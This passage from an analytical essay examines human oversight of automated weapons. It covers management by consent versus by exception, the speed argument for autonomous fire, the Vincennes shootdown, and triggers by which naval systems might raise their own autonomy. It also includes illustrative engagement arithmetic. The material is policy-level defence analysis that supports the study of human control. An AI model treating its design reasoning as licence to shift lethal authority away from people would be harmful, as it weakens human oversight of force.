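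In the same survey, 78.2 percent of the pilots said that automation had surprised them. Substantial numbers thought that overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both. In Olson's earlier work with Sarter, more than 75 percent of the override problems that pilots reported concerned reprogramming the automation, and the rest concerned taking manual control. A weapon operator who can stop a shot with one button is in a better position than one who has to correct the track's identity in a menu, even though both have a veto.

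The survey shows what pilots want, but not whether they use their consent well. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the clearance combined incompatible goals or because the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots could refuse what the automation proposed, but they often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly when the automation had carried out the clearance inappropriately, and they were most likely to miss this when it did more than they expected.

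For example, when a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete the altitude restrictions for the old approach, on the assumption that the pilot will want a new descent path. But if the aircraft is only moving to a parallel runway, the controller still expects the crew to meet those restrictions. According to Olson, pilots often miss the deletion because they check the instruments only for what they expect to see, which is the new runway. An air defence operator could make a similar mistake by approving a shot at a missile without noticing that the system had merged the missile's track with that of a nearby aircraft.

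More time would not have prevented every error. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the right page still missed the error on it, because the page was crowded with numbers that looked alike. His 1999 doctoral study tested a system that loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. Pilots who used it were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their own. When the aircraft then climbed, some tried to diagnose a faulty autopilot. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in the aircraft were the least likely to catch the system's mistakes. Olson suggests this may be because they had forgotten part of their training and did not yet have enough experience to make up for it.

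These were airline pilots handling descents, so their error rate is a poor guide to the rate on a warship. The 2001 experiment may even have made them look more reliable than they would be in routine use, because every descent had something wrong with it. An operator whose system is right hundreds of times in a row has much less reason to look for the next mistake.

### Experiments with uncrewed aircraft

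Two experiments with simulated uncrewed aircraft resemble the weapon operator's job more closely, but their results differ. In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper varied the level of automation, the quality of the decision aid and the number of vehicles that one person controlled while searching for targets. People clearly performed better under management by consent than under manual control or management by exception.

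*Mitigation of human supervisory control wait times through automation strategies* describes the MIT experiment, in which each operator managed four highly autonomous aircraft with orders to destroy a set of targets in limited time. The researchers gave each group of operators one of four increasing levels of help with scheduling, and had each operator work at both a low and a high tempo of replanning. The highest level, management by exception, produced the best results on several measures, but the operators who had it also showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it against other evidence.

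The results may differ because the two tasks left different kinds of judgment to the operator. In the MIT experiment someone had chosen the targets beforehand, and the operator mainly had to get four aircraft to the right places on time, so requiring approval added little except delay. The other task required operators to find targets, so a pause before the machine acted had more chance of catching a mistake. If so, management by exception suits a weapon better when a person has already picked the targets than when the machine picks them from whatever appears on the radar. But two experiments with different displays and different measures of success can't establish this.

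Automation bias also appeared in Rovira's simulated battle, where people made the final choice of target themselves, so it isn't confined to management by exception. Olson describes a similar result from a study of a flight-planning aid that didn't account for where bad weather was heading. Pilots often accepted its risky routes. They had full authority to reject the plan, but the aid's reasoning was too complex to check easily.

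### When an approval or a veto involves judgment

The usual argument for requiring an operator's consent before a weapon engages a target is that it makes someone decide. Billings argued early on that consent was valuable only if it was informed, and that researchers still had to work out how to stop it from becoming perfunctory.

Time pressure makes that harder. Olson cites a review of experiments, which found that people in a hurry use less information or use it more superficially, give more weight to the cues they consider important, and settle on a single strategy. An operator with a long queue might settle on approving anything low and fast. That is an if-then rule, much like a doctrine statement on an Aegis ship, but he would have made it up in the middle of an attack. A rule that the ship's officers wrote and tested months earlier is probably better. Requiring this operator's consent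 would slow the defence without adding much judgment.

Even so, reflexive approval differs from automatic fire because the operator can stop when something looks odd, and the weapon does nothing if he is injured, absent or distracted. Needing his approval protects a passing airliner when nobody is paying attention, but it also leaves the ship open to attack, as USS Stark was in 1987.

A veto can involve more judgment than a reflexive approval. An officer is judging the target if he has a full minute to consider one track, with a camera image of it and a clear statement of why the system classified it as hostile, even if the system will fire unless he stops it. Automation can help by removing other work. Studies of pilots monitoring automatic landing approaches suggest that they can detect failures better when automation lowers their workload without hiding what the system is doing.

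However, the information has to be good. Olson observes that automated systems usually show what they are doing but give little information about why. He argues that pilots who can't judge whether an action is acceptable are likely either to accept it blindly or to interfere with a correct one. On a ship, such interference means calling off a shot at a real missile. He recommends displays that give the reason for an action, and alerts that draw attention through colour or sound, since an operator may never look at a warning buried in a menu.

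Management by exception also requires people to watch for rare events, which they do poorly, and better displays only partly solve this problem. Planners in the 1990s wanted airliners to choose their own routes while air traffic controllers stood by to step in when aircraft could not resolve a conflict themselves or the airspace became too crowded. The controllers would have taken over at the hardest moment, after a period with little to do. An operator who only vetoes shots is in much the same position when an attack follows a quiet watch.

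Because monitoring so often fails, Olson wants procedures to focus on catching errors while people are instructing the machine. Aegis crews already do this when they run their doctrine against local traffic with the fire-inhibit switch set to red. People can examine a rule at leisure, which seems a better use of their judgment than a string of five-second checks. This approach catches only mistakes that someone can foresee, so it reduces the need for a veto but doesn't remove it.

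Armed forces could test whether operators judge each request before approving it. Trainers could insert false requests into an exercise, such as an airliner that the system has labelled as a missile, and count how many the operators refuse. A record in which the operator approved every request proves little, because the system may have been right every time. If operators approve false requests as readily as real ones, requiring their approval only adds delay. The same exercise would test a veto, and repeating it with different time limits would show how much time operators need.

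### Asking before a change of mode

The same two defaults apply when a system proposes to switch itself to automatic fire. In the example of the three tracks, if the system requests permission to switch and the operator doesn't answer, the ship stays in the mode that requires approval. If the system instead announces the switch and gives him eight seconds to veto it, and he misses the announcement, it can fire at both unchecked tracks and at every later track that meets its criteria.

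Failing to veto a change of mode is therefore more dangerous than failing to veto a shot. An operator who misses the notice of a mode change allows an unknown number of engagements instead of one, and he may go on believing that nothing will happen until he approves it. This is a good case for requiring consent to the change of mode even on a ship that uses management by exception for individual shots.

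With ten tracks at five seconds each, a single operator would need 50 seconds to approve every engagement, compared with four seconds to decide about the mode. He may therefore have time to consent to the change in an attack that is too fast for him to consent to each shot. The decision about the mode still takes time away from checking tracks. If he spends four of his eight seconds on it, the remaining four are too few to check even one track. He would lose less of that time if the system asked at the first sign of an attack, before the queue had formed.

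The operator's consent would have to be informed. In the runway example, an operator who agrees to automatic fire because he is thinking of four missiles may not realise that the new mode also covers a slow aircraft to the north. The request should list the tracks that the system would fire at immediately and name the kinds of track that would still need approval. It could also propose a narrower change, such as automatic fire against those four missiles only. A short list is quicker to check than a general description of the mode, and it makes the automation less likely to do more than the operator expected.

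Announcing a change and allowing a veto makes more sense for actions the crew can easily reverse. The MD-11 airliner went further with some subsystems. If it detected a loss of hydraulic fluid, for example, it automatically shut down the affected pumps and then notified the pilots. Billings accepted that this seemed to lighten their workload, but noted that it put a heavy burden on the designer, who had to make sure the automatic action was always appropriate and never made things worse. Designers can meet that standard more easily for a pump than for a missile launch.

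Some of a ship's defensive actions are more like the pump. Warming up a gun or preparing decoys for launch harms nobody by itself, so the system could announce these steps and take them unless someone objected. On USS Stark, where the watch saw no danger, a request to bring the Phalanx out of stand-by might well have gone unanswered. A system that needed only the absence of a veto could have readied the gun anyway, provided that the gun worked and nobody vetoed the step.

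## The argument from machine speed and its critics

Asking a crew to approve a change of mode works only if someone has a few seconds to answer. People who want weapons to switch themselves doubt that anyone will. Their argument has four steps:

1. An attack may leave very little time between detection and impact.
2. A person needs longer than that to judge every target.
3. The delay costs lives.
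4. The machine should therefore take over when the person cannot keep up.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued along these lines in March 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He imagined the United States having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said an automatic counterattack would carry little risk because it would take place in space against something already attacking. He also asked who could object to a laser that shot down drones by itself while the soldiers on a base slept. Pirate Wires reports that he suggested AI could tell a decoy from a real missile in those 90 seconds, in which case the machine would identify the target as well as fire at it.

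Michael was explaining the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and refused to let it run fully autonomous weapons. He said that Anthropic offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for drone swarms, and that he turned them down because he couldn't predict every use the military might need over the next twenty years. Anthropic disputes parts of this account. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview broadcast by WBUR (2026) that today's AI systems are "nowhere near reliable enough" for such weapons, and asked who would oversee a large army of drones.

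Amodei first objects to the fourth step, arguing that even if people are too slow, a fast machine that picks the wrong target doesn't save the people it was meant to protect. This objection applies less directly to the rules on an Aegis ship. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) explains that older systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow if-then code that engineers can trace, while a machine-learning model learns its rules from data and can fail without warning in conditions unlike those it was trained on.

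Naval officers have described real attacks in terms close to Michael's. The Palestine Chronicle quotes Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then commander of the US Fifth Fleet, as saying that a Houthi missile took about 75 seconds from launch to impact, which gave a destroyer's captain 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot it down. Captains and crews still made these decisions. CBS News reported that four American warships had shot down more than a dozen Houthi anti-ship ballistic missiles, with crews often having only seconds to choose whether to engage and with what. A short warning therefore doesn't by itself put an attack beyond human control, because the number of missiles arriving together also matters.

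### How many missiles one operator can handle

A ship's radar can't see a low-flying missile until the missile comes over the horizon. The distance in kilometres is about

D = 4.12 × (√H + √h)

where H is the height of the radar and h the height of the missile, both in metres. The factor 4.12 accounts for the curve of the Earth and for the slight bending of radar waves in normal air. With a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, D is about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 850 metres per second it takes 32.

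Suppose 15 seconds go to steps no operator can speed up, such as confirming the track and getting an interceptor to the missile, and the operator needs 10 seconds to decide about each missile. If the missiles all appear at once, one operator can handle seven of the slower ones but only one of the faster ones.

| Radar height | Missile speed | Warning time | Missiles one operator can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
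| 20 m (ship) | 300 m/s | 92 s | 7 |
| 20 m (ship) | 850 m/s | 32 s | 1 |
| 40 m (taller mast) | 300 m/s | 117 s | 10 |
| 40 m (taller mast) | 850 m/s | 41 s | 2 |
| 3,000 m (aircraft) | 300 m/s | 782 s | 76 |
| 3,000 m (aircraft) | 850 m/s | 276 s | 26 |

These figures are illustrative, and the delays are assumed. Nobody could make 76 careful decisions in a row, and an interceptor's flight time depends on how far it has to go. The numbers still support the first two steps of the argument when several fast missiles attack a ship that has only its own radar. The time available also depends partly on what a navy buys, since a radar aircraft gives an operator far more time than any plausible improvement in his reactions would.

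With drones, the difficulty is more often their number. If a base detects small drones at 3 kilometres and they fly at 50 metres per second, it has 60 seconds before they arrive. With the same allowances, one operator can deal with four drones in that time. A swarm of fifty would require thirteen operators, each handling different drones, and few bases would keep that many on duty all night.

### Switching on before the attack

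The arithmetic is a good argument for automatic engagement, but a much weaker one for letting the machine choose when automatic engagement begins. A person who can't approve fifty shots can still approve one change of mode, often before the attack starts. The commander of Michael's sleeping soldiers knows when they will go to bed and can switch the laser to automatic at dusk.

The operator may have time to decide about the mode even after the radar has detected the missiles. Against the faster missiles, the operator has 17 seconds left after the fixed delay, which is enough for one ten-second decision. With the radar at a height of 20 metres, a missile would have to fly faster than about 1,100 metres per second to leave too little time for that decision.

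Attacks also come in series. According to Task & Purpose, the destroyer USS Carney faced twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles over ten hours in the Red Sea. Her crew had only seconds to assess a missile threat and decide how to respond, but after the first few weapons they knew they were under attack, and they had hours to choose a mode.

Leaving an automatic mode on for hours endangers aircraft flying through the area. If each of those fourteen threats had required automatic fire for a minute and a half, the total would have been 21 minutes. An automatic mode left on for the full ten hours would have exposed passing aircraft for nearly thirty times as long. A system that switched to automatic mode only when needed could in principle reduce this exposure, which is a better argument for it than speed alone. But the risk would fall by less than that ratio. If the same software decides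 when to switch and identifies the targets, then when it mistakes an airliner for a missile, it will both turn on the automatic mode and target the airliner.

Supporters of system-invoked shifts argue more convincingly that some attacks come as a surprise and some operators don't switch in time. Operators don't turn on an automatic mode against an attack they don't expect, as the crew of USS Stark showed in 1987. If an uncrewed vehicle loses contact with its controllers, there may also be nobody to change its mode. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls lost communications the strongest operational case for taking people out of the immediate decision, but adds that the risk of unintended attacks is highest in that situation because nobody can call the weapon back.

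The system therefore needs to raise its own level of autonomy only in the fairly small set of cases where no operator could have raised it in time and keeping the system at the higher level throughout would have been too dangerous. Even in those cases, a person could have decided beforehand when the system may make the change.

### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt largely accepts the premise about speed. She argues that training can make people faster at using rules of thumb but can't speed up careful deliberation. She therefore proposes that commanders deliberate before the operation and record the result in an advance control directive. She borrowed the idea from medicine, where an advance care directive states which treatments a patient wants if he later becomes unable to decide.

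Much of the proposal concerns preparation. A commander works through possible engagements in simulation with legal advisers, engineers and operational experts. They slow events down enough to examine each decision, then set the machine's options and trigger conditions. The directive describes the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it is meant for, the missions it covers, the legal limits, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for which functions. It also provides for a record that investigators can check.

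Devitt mainly has in mind systems that people can't reach or can't follow in real time. A ship could use a shorter directive for surprise attacks. For example, a captain might direct that the Phalanx may go automatic for three minutes if a hostile fire-control radar locks on to the ship and nobody acknowledges the alarm within five seconds. The directive would cover only inbound tracks below 50 metres, and only when no friendly helicopter is within two miles. This pre-authorised shift would cover a crew that failed to react, while the time limit and the helicopter condition would reduce the harm from a false alarm. Aegis crews already write this kind of rule for individual tracks, and the directive would extend it to the weapon's mode.

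Devitt warns, citing extensive evidence, that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and few planning conversations cover what eventually happens. Combat is at least as hard to foresee. She sees some hope because designers can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, and it can't depart from what the commander authorised.

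That last feature can also be a weakness. In a hospital, a relative or doctor reads the directive at the bedside and may realise that the patient never imagined this situation. On the ship, the computer applies the captain's conditions whether or not they still make sense. A crew member who can cancel the mode partly solves this problem, but in a surprise attack he may be the same person who didn't answer the alarm.

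*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) faces a similar difficulty. It argues that commanders should set a machine's purpose, limits and acceptable risk instead of controlling it from moment to moment. The proposal draws on mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and trusting them to work out how. By the paper's own assessment, machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. A human gunner under a standing order can notice that the target is an airliner and hold fire, and commanders trust him with the order partly because he might do so.

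Devitt argues only that an autonomous weapon should have a directive if the weapon is justified in a particular case, and she doesn't claim that any particular weapon is justified. She also holds that a commander who approves a directive on partial information can't fully bear responsibility for the result. That standard would be hard to meet for a captain who inherits a long directive a week before sailing.

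### USS Vincennes, 1988

Even a directive written in calm conditions would depend on the machine identifying its targets correctly. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The case supports both sides of the argument about speed.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report for the Navy, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), found that about three minutes and 40 seconds passed between Captain Will Rogers first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of his ship's guns had jammed, and sharp turns threw books and loose equipment around the combat information centre. His crew told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship, but the recorded radar data showed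 the aircraft climbing steadily, and its transponder was sending only a civilian code.

First, an operator wrongly reported the aircraft as an F-14. He had selected it as it took off, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment kept receiving transponder signals from near the airfield, which military aircraft also used. It picked up a military code, probably from a plane on the ground. Later, another sailor repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own display should have shown it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested that he had unconsciously fitted the data to what he expected.

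The Navy historian Cox (2018) reports in *The Fog of War* that the computer had given the airliner's old track number to an American jet far away. When Rogers asked about the old number, the crew correctly told him that this track, now the jet's, was descending. Stress and a confusing computer may both have contributed, so the case isn't simply one of operators mishandling good data.

The strongest support for automation in Fogarty's report is his opinion that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the combat system's data. The system measured the altitude correctly, but frightened crew members misjudged it. Correct altitude data doesn't identify an aircraft, however, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking.

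Whether automatic fire would have spared the airliner depends on the rule for firing. When the first missile hit, the aircraft was at 13,500 feet and 383 knots, or about 4,100 metres and 197 metres per second. A rule for firing on fast missiles below 50 metres would not have applied to it. A rule for firing on hostile aircraft that come within 20 nautical miles and don't answer warnings would have, because the airliner didn't answer and the crew had already mistakenly entered it in the computer as an F-14. The system would then have fired sooner than the crew did. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away, roughly a minute and a half later.

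A weapon that raised its own autonomy when its operators were overloaded would probably have done so on the Vincennes, where the crew was dealing with a gunfight, an approaching aircraft and a crowded voice circuit at once. That overload also caused the wrong identification in the computer.

Only one of the ship's two Phalanx guns was working that morning. The crew had it in automatic mode with a "hold fire" order in place, so it was ready but could not shoot. The Stark and A-6 cases suggest a similar separation of readiness from permission to fire.

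David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft. According to Cox, Carlson pointed a missile radar at it and saw no reaction. He noted that it was climbing and giving off no signals typical of an F-14, and concluded that it was an airliner. He didn't pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Carlson's ship wasn't in a gunfight and the aircraft wasn't heading straight for it. But it does show that a person could reach the right answer in the time available, and that a radio call might have helped more than a faster weapon.

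The officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that the correct altitude alone would have settled the matter. If he was right, better use of the machine's data might not have saved the airliner. Faster decisions by a machine also can't make up for evidence that its sensors haven't collected. Fogarty observed that naval weapons "often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate", and he regarded sight as the only positive way to tell a civilian aircraft from a hostile one.

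### What a delay is worth

Some critics of the speed argument accept that people slow a weapon down but think the delay is worthwhile. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, would give machines more freedom to gather and sort information but require immediate human evaluation and approval for choosing and engaging a target. They argue that the delay can allow more accurate judgement, and that only people can assess whether an attack's harm would be proportionate.

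This argument is persuasive when the extra time brings new evidence or a second opinion. It is much less persuasive when two missiles are approaching at 850 metres per second, because the operator has no time left for the second after dealing with the first. Delay also does not always improve judgement. Rogers waited, but nobody around him used the time to check the altitude on a display directly in front of his air-warfare adviser.

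Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a compromise in which Congress would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defensive systems. For the faster missiles, only three such windows would fit one after another into the 17 seconds available. If the windows ran at the same time, the system could meet the legal minimum for every missile even though the operator had no realistic chance of checking more than one.

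The exclusion would avoid this problem, but it would probably exempt many of the weapons to which the speed argument applies best. The rule would then mainly restrain weapons that do not need to react quickly, such as a drone looking for vehicles. That would still be useful, because the case for speed is weaker for attacking a parked truck than for stopping a missile. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations discussion in mid-2026 said that the United States was using some of its new autonomous weapons in the war with Iran.

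### When two automatic systems face each other

If both sides have weapons that react by themselves, one mistaken reaction can set off another. In *Army of None*, Scharre calls the extreme case a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs helped drive American share prices down and back up within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no outside authority can halt opposing armed forces.

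Suppose two rival warships have the same rule, which switches a ship to automatic mode when the other's fire-control radar locks on to it. A ship in automatic mode locks its own radar on to the nearest threat. A faulty receiver on the first ship reports a lock that didn't happen. The first ship switches to automatic and locks on to the second, which then does the same. Within seconds both are ready to fire, although neither captain has decided anything and the rule looked reasonable for each ship by itself.

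The risk depends on how readily one reaction provokes the next. If each reaction provokes another with probability r, the first one leads on average to

r / (1 − r)

more. With r at 0.5 that is one more reaction, and with r at 0.9 it is nine. A person who stops to look can lower r, unless he is as convinced of an attack as the crew of the Vincennes was.

Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that such interactions would be especially hard to foresee, because neither side can test its software against the other's. A navy can test its own doctrine against local air traffic, but it has no access to the enemy's control program. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame about a crisis in East Asia in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game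 shows that this can happen under its designers' assumptions, but not how often it would happen at sea.

The RAND players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. This is a reason to be wary of weapons that change their own mode, because an opponent who detects the change could mistake it for a deliberate threat from a commander.

Defenders of automatic systems can reply that stopping a missile kills nobody and gives the other side little reason to retaliate. Michael makes this kind of argument about hitting an attacking object in space. An automatic defence may also reduce the pressure to shoot first. Rogers had to decide before the supposed fighter came close enough to use its weapons. A captain who trusted his ship to stop anything the aircraft launched could have waited longer, and at a shorter distance someone might have recognised it as an airliner.

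These replies work best if the automatic mode covers only incoming missiles and a person must still approve any shot at the aircraft or ship that launched them. A person then makes the decision most likely to widen a conflict, as long as the computer doesn't mistake an aircraft for a missile. Aegis doctrine statements already allow this arrangement.

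## What could trigger a weapon to raise its own autonomy

A weapon that changes its own mode needs a trigger it can measure. Researchers usually sort possible triggers into external events, the operator's performance, signals from the operator's body, models of the operator's workload, and combinations of these. Most of their work comes from ships' operations rooms, cockpits and control rooms, where the machine takes over tasks such as identifying a track, and little of it concerns firing.

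### External events

An event trigger reacts to something outside the operator. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, by Tjerk de Greef and Henryk Arciszewski, gives several examples. One is a hostile missile that the crew hasn't engaged by the time it reaches a certain distance. Another is a track that is still unidentified when it crosses a line called the identification safety range. The software only has to compare the track's range with a limit.

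A range limit is used to estimate the time left before impact, so a fixed limit suits only one speed. A missile 10 kilometres away will arrive in 33 seconds at 300 metres per second, but in only 12 seconds at 850. With the fixed delay of 15 seconds from the earlier example, a 10-kilometre trigger is too late for the faster missile. Dividing the range by the closing speed gives the time left, which can be used as the trigger instead. A trigger set at 25 seconds would activate when the slower missile is 7.5 kilometres away and when the faster one is about 21 kilometres away.

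Event triggers can raise autonomy before anyone has fallen behind. But they depend on correct identification, and they can't distinguish a track the operator has overlooked from one he is deliberately leaving alone. De Greef and Arciszewski acknowledge that an operator who hasn't acted may be "postponing a decision with potentially far-reaching consequences". Captain Rogers of USS Vincennes let the supposed fighter come in from 20 miles to about 10 before he fired, and a trigger set at 20 miles would have treated his caution as a lapse.

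The difference between failing to act and choosing not to act also affects whether crews would accept the machine. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports a suggestion by Inagaki and Sheridan that operators may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. On a ship, the software would have to distinguish a missile the crew had missed from one they had decided not to fire at. A control that marks a track as "seen, holding fire" would make this possible, but it would add one more button to press at a busy moment.

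### Operator performance

A performance trigger raises the weapon's autonomy when the operator gets slower or makes more mistakes. Laboratory studies often measure this by giving the operator an artificial second task. Nobody would give a crew under attack an extra task, so a ship's software has to measure performance on the main one.

*A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control* (de Greef and Arciszewski, 2007) describes a trigger based on how long an officer takes to acknowledge a signal that the system has new information about a track. The system sets a threshold by averaging the officer's times over several scenarios and adding one standard error, a measure of the average's uncertainty. For one Dutch officer, the average was 32.9 seconds and the standard error 3 seconds, so any response slower than 35.9 seconds would have given the system more authority.

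The researchers tested the rule on recordings from an earlier trial in which the system could not change its level. In one scenario with 21 signals, seven of the officer's answers exceeded the threshold. Another stayed just under it, though the researchers thought it probably should have counted. A rule that gives the machine more authority after a third of all signals seems far too sensitive for a weapon. Part of the problem is that the rule uses the standard error, which shrinks as the system collects more data. The longer the system observed an officer, the more readily it would react to answers only a little slower than usual. The standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary, would work better.

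The trigger also comes late, because the operator has to fall behind before the software can detect it. The faster missile in the earlier example hits the ship 32 seconds after it comes over the horizon, so a system that waited 35.9 seconds for an answer would react after the impact. A weapon would need a much shorter threshold and would have to tolerate more false alarms. The software also has nothing to measure between signals, and in the recorded scenario two signals were more than seven minutes apart.

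### Signals from the body

Physiological triggers use measures such as brain activity, heart-rate variability, breathing and the electrical response of the skin. Software compares these measures with the operator's usual values and raises the weapon's autonomy when the difference passes a limit. Unlike a performance trigger, a physiological trigger has data to use even when the operator has nothing to acknowledge.

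However, physiological readings reflect extra work only after a delay. They may also show strain in someone who is coping well by trying harder, and the machine would then take work away from an operator who didn't need help. O'Hara and Higgins add that the readings can rise and fall quickly, so the mode could change every few seconds when they are close to the threshold. Using two thresholds, as in Chu and Rouse's simulator, would reduce this problem. A minimum time in each mode would also reduce it, but would keep a weapon's automatic fire going after the reason for it had gone. De Greef and Arciszewski left physiological triggers out of their naval work because colleagues had found them difficult to use in command and control.

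### Models of workload

A model estimates the operator's workload from the situation instead of measuring the operator. Mark Neerincx's model, the basis for the Dutch naval work, uses the share of time the operator is busy, the complexity of the information he handles, and how often he has to switch between tasks. A common rule of thumb is that people shouldn't be busy more than 70 to 80 percent of the time.

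A trigger that measures only how much of the time operators are busy can misjudge their workload. TNO's *System Design & Cognitive Task Load* (2009) gives measurements from the ship control centres of three Dutch frigates. Crews were busy 84 percent of the time in a scenario meant to be typical, and 79 percent in one meant to be extreme. Such a trigger would therefore have rated the extreme scenario as easier, although it required nearly three times as many task switches per minute.

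For air defence, de Greef and Arciszewski tested a simpler estimate of workload, based on the number of tracks and how many of them are difficult. Eighteen students worked through scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved like hostile ones, and rated their workload every 100 seconds. The ratings rose clearly with each step. Because the total number of tracks and the number of difficult ones rose together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

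Unlike measurements of the operator, a model can also forecast workload. De Greef and Arciszewski suggest projecting each track's course and speed a few minutes ahead and counting how many tracks will enter the operator's sector. Brand and Schulte's *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (2021) describes a simulator-based assistant for military helicopter crews that adapts to the crew's current and future tasks. On a ship, the forecast would be weakest in a surprise attack, because the count would leave out a missile below the radar horizon.

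### The Dutch naval prototype

These methods fail for different reasons, so one can partly make up for another. De Greef, Arciszewski and their colleagues combined several in an experimental combat management system, the software a ship's crew uses to follow tracks and respond to them. In their design, the person and the machine work on every track at the same time. Each produces its own assessment of what the track is, and the software compares the two. Normally the system uses the person's assessment. It can give the machine more authority by using the machine's assessment instead, and it can do this for one task on one group of tracks without changing anything else.

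Neerincx (2009), in *Intelligent User Experience Engineering*, a set of lecture slides, lists five levels:

| Level | What the machine does with its own view of a track | Does it alert the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| MANUAL | Gives no support | No |
| ADVICE | Shows its view if the operator asks | No |
| CONSENT | Points out new information or a disagreement, and the operator decides | Yes |
| VETO | Acts on its view, and the operator can intervene | Yes |
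| SYSTEM | Acts on its view | No |

CONSENT here requires less of the machine than management by consent does, since the machine doesn't have to propose an action and wait for approval. In a busy period, identification of ordinary traffic might move from CONSENT to VETO while the operator kept handling the suspicious tracks himself.

The operator also sets limits beforehand, which *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009) calls working agreements. These agreements fix a lowest and a highest level of automation, so that the system can't take over more than the operator intended. The system chooses when to shift between levels within those limits, so each shift is pre-authorised.

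Two mechanisms change the level of autonomy. The first takes over work when the operator is overloaded and returns it when the workload falls. It detects overload from a growing number of disagreements between the two views, slower reactions to signals, and the workload expected from the tracks. The second is a backup for a single track that the operator has missed, and it uses the range limits described above.

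Four warfare officers and four assistants from the Dutch navy tested the system in simulated scenarios of about 20 minutes. Two scenarios were close to war, and two involved smuggling with a possible terrorist attack. The researchers compared a system fixed at CONSENT with one that adapted. Neerincx reports that the crews identified tracks, including hostile ones, faster with the adaptive system, with no change in correctness, workload or awareness of the situation. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, a 2010 article that appears to describe the same trial, reports efficiency gains of 60 percent overall and 65 percent in the more complicated scenarios, with no negative side effects.

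The result is encouraging for identification, but it doesn't show that the trigger chose good moments to switch. The adaptive system let the machine identify some tracks itself, and this alone could explain the speed. A comparison with a system fixed at VETO would have helped to separate this effect from that of the trigger's timing. Eight people are also too few to rule out a small rise in errors. According to Neerincx's slides, the system sometimes overruled users who had already made a decision, a problem that the article's summary doesn't mention. This would be more serious with a weapon, because an officer can't undo a shot the way he can correct a label that the machine has changed.

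De Greef and Arciszewski checked their measures against the runs without adaptation. In the smuggling scenarios, more of the tracks were ambiguous, participants reacted more slowly and more signals waited for attention. Yet the participants didn't rate their workload higher. The researchers think the participants coped by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting more risk outside it. One participant admitted he should have given the highest rating for much of the time, because he hadn't finished the work. A system that asked operators whether they were overloaded could therefore miss the overload.

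The number of unanswered signals may also be a poor measure of whether an operator is coping. The warfare officers left more signals waiting than the assistants did, probably because officers normally concentrate on the hard cases and leave the easy ones to an assistant, but here they worked without one. A trigger tuned on assistants might therefore activate when an officer was only prioritizing sensibly.

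The researchers don't describe the machine releasing a weapon, and the faster times that Neerincx reports are for identification. Their scheme could in principle extend to firing, because they include engagement among the tasks that a crew carries out on a track, and one of their triggers is a hostile missile that nobody has engaged. De Greef and Alex Leveringhaus later applied the same design to decisions about military force in *Design for responsibility* (2015), where the two views and the working agreements serve to ensure that human operators use appropriate information when they decide.

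*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from TNO, applies adaptive automation to a fleet of uncrewed boats. Before a mission, someone can lock critical tasks to "human-approved execution", which prevents the system from switching them to autonomous execution during the mission. The lock is only a partial barrier to a weapon raising its own autonomy, because a locked task goes ahead either when a person approves it or when a visible veto timer runs out. This is management by exception, so an action can go ahead without anyone having approved it. The design is still a concept, and naval experts have tried it only in small evaluations.

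### When a switch is worth the risk

Suppose a trigger has gone off. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, D the loss from delay if the weapon stays in its current mode during a real attack, and W the loss from wrong engagements if it switches when there is no attack. Switching avoids an expected loss of pD and adds an expected loss of (1 − p)W, so the weapon should switch only if

p > W / (W + D)

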